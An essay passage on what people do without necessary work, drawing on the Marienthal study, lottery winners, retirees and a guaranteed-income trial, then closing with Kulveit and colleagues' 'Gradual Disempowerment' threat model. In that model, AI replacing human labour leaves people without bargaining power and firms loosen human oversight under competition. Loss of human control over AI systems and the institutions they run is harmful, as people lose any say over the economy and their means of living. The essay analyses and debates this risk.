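In 1933, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed in stages between June 1929 and February 1930. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), the researchers spent six months in the field and gathered records on 478 families. They also offered clinics and other help, which let them observe people without appearing to study them.

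The English edition, *Marienthal*, reports how men spent each half of the day. The figures are for every hundred men.

| Main activity | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Idleness, such as sitting at home or standing in the street | 35 | 41 |
| The Workmen's Club, mostly for cards, chess and talk | 14 | 16 |
| Inactivity with small household tasks | 31 | 21 |
| Larger household tasks, such as chopping wood | 12 | 15 |
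| Looking after children | 6 | 5 |
| Radio, handiwork and other small activities | 2 | 2 |

Men who filled in hourly time sheets could account for little of the day, and some allotted an hour to a task that took five minutes. *When Men Eat Dogs* (McMurry, 1933) reports that the researchers timed people walking through the village at noon. The men averaged a mile and a half an hour, and only six of the 68 reached their destination without stopping. Thirty-one had left their watches at home.

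They also did less of what they used to do for pleasure. Library loans fell by 49% from 1929 to 1931, although the library had stopped charging and recently acquired more books. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60%, even with a cheap rate for the unemployed. A lighter paper with the same politics cost more than twice as much but lost only 27% of its subscriptions. The party lost a third of its members in the village but almost none of its share of the vote. *Marienthal* concludes that people kept their convictions, but that these had "lost their motivating power". This closely resembles disengagement, although no machine had taken over the villagers' aims.

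Poverty is an alternative explanation. Families lived on about a quarter of their former wages, and many people were hungry or had no decent shoes. Families whom the researchers classed as "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult or equivalent, while the "apathetic" had 19. Relief rules also discouraged activity, because people who took casual work could lose their payments, and neighbours reported them.

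The women shared this poverty but kept their sense of time. Housework was the main activity for 75% of the women in the morning and 42% in the afternoon, and mending old clothes took longer than ever. This suggests that poverty alone did not empty the men's days. Many men lacked tasks they regarded as theirs, even though the village still had necessary work they could have done. One woman complained that she spent all day patching the children's clothes and that her husband, who could have learned to sew, couldn't understand why she never finished.

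Necessary work at home was not enough for the women either. Many wanted to go back to the factory, even though working there had meant doing housework half the night. Several said they missed the company as well as the wages.

Olechnowicz (2005), in *Unemployed Workers, 'Enforced Leisure' and Education for 'the Right Use of Leisure'*, describes British writers in the 1930s who were more hopeful and saw unemployment as a liberating form of leisure, provided that workers learned to use it well. Marienthal gives reason to doubt that view, but it is a poor test of Keynes's prediction, which was about people who had plenty.

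### Lottery winners and retired people

Lottery winners have more money and can keep their jobs. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. They compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts, so luck alone explained the difference. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5% of the average. The reduction began at once, lasted more than ten years and came mostly from shorter hours. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

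The response would probably be larger if people worked only because they had to. But the prize did not remove the need to work. Spread over thirty years at 2% interest, a million kronor comes to about 45,000 a year, while average earnings in the sample were about 200,000. The study also measured only earnings, not what winners did with their extra time. In a later survey, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, so the money did not generally cause the breakdown Keynes feared.

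Retirement comes closer to a life without necessary paid work. Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans (2021) examined its effect on sense of purpose in a survey that followed 8,113 older Americans. People in poor health may retire early and also feel less purpose, so simply comparing retirees with workers would be misleading. The researchers instead estimated the effect using the ages at which Social Security gives people a reason to retire. They found that retirement increased sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked.

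Some retired people also start doing work themselves again that they could pay others to do. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst (2005) found that American households spent less on food after retirement but ate as well as before, because they spent more time shopping and cooking. This fits Keynes's expectation that people with free time would do more for themselves, but cooking also saves money, so the finding does not show how many would cook if a machine did it equally well for free.

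Retired people have usually had decades of work in which to form interests and friendships, and most people regard their rest as earned. Someone who never expects to have a job may find it harder to develop a purpose, or easier if she isn't raised to judge herself by her job.

### A guaranteed income

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied younger people, aged 21 to 40, who had low incomes and lived in Texas or Illinois. Two charities gave 1,000 of them an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%. The results come from official earnings records, surveys and time diaries that participants filled in on a phone.

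People who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and the share with a job was 3.9 percentage points lower. Not counting the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.

Participants used most of the extra time for leisure, and a little for travel other than commuting. The study ruled out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Participants did not spend significantly more time with friends or family, find better jobs or gain more qualifications, though some younger people may have studied more. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but not in the second or third.

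None of this requires a change of goals. A woman who has always valued an evening at home slightly less than an evening's pay will stay home once she has more money, because the pay now matters less to her. The clearest change in plans concerned business. People who received the larger payment were more likely to have an idea for a business and to expect to start one, but not significantly more likely to actually start one. The money may have given them a new goal or made an old one feasible.

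Critics of a guaranteed income can point out that few people used the time for study or care. Supporters can answer that an hour or two a week is too little for a new vocation, and that it is reasonable for tired people to want rest. Participants also knew when the payments would end, so giving up a career would have been rash.

In each of these cases, other people kept working. They paid for relief in Marienthal and pay for pensions now, and people without jobs judged themselves against those who had them. If nobody had a job, people might feel less shame. The Marienthal researchers suspected that despair set in later there because nearly everyone had lost work together. But a society without jobs would also have no employed majority whose taxes and votes kept the payments going.

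### Keeping goals but losing the power to pursue them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. People influence these institutions openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being necessary. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and she has money to spend because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of all spending, and about 60% of national income goes to workers.

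If AI does people's work, wages fall and people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. Governments have had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights because they needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to do either. Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them used to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation.

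Kulveit and colleagues think people might not stop this in time. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and companies that grow rich from AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have little say over what the economy does. In the more severe one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems put these to more profitable uses.

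In such a world, a library's board might want exactly what it wanted before and state it perfectly, but it would still fail because the council would no longer have a reason to pay for educated townspeople. None of the four effects of delegation describes this failure. Even Suits's games would be at risk, because some of them, such as golf, take a lot of land. Goals might change as well, because culture shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge.

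The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages first rise and then collapse as the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero. If progress stopped while people still did some important tasks better than AI, at least some people would keep some bargaining power.

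The historical evidence that being needed protects people is also mixed. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved, yet took their labour by force. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political influence in many countries because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote in states that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to grow old. Among states that rely on oil income, Norway has remained a democracy, while some Gulf monarchies provide generously for their citizens but give them little say in government.

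Laws can override competitive pressure. Many countries banned child labour even though it lowered factories' costs. A law could likewise require human control of important decisions, or give everybody a share in the companies that own AI systems. But the campaigners who won earlier protections could often threaten to strike, and that threat would not work for people whose labour nobody needs. People would be in a stronger position if they secured their votes and their share of ownership while employers still depended on them.
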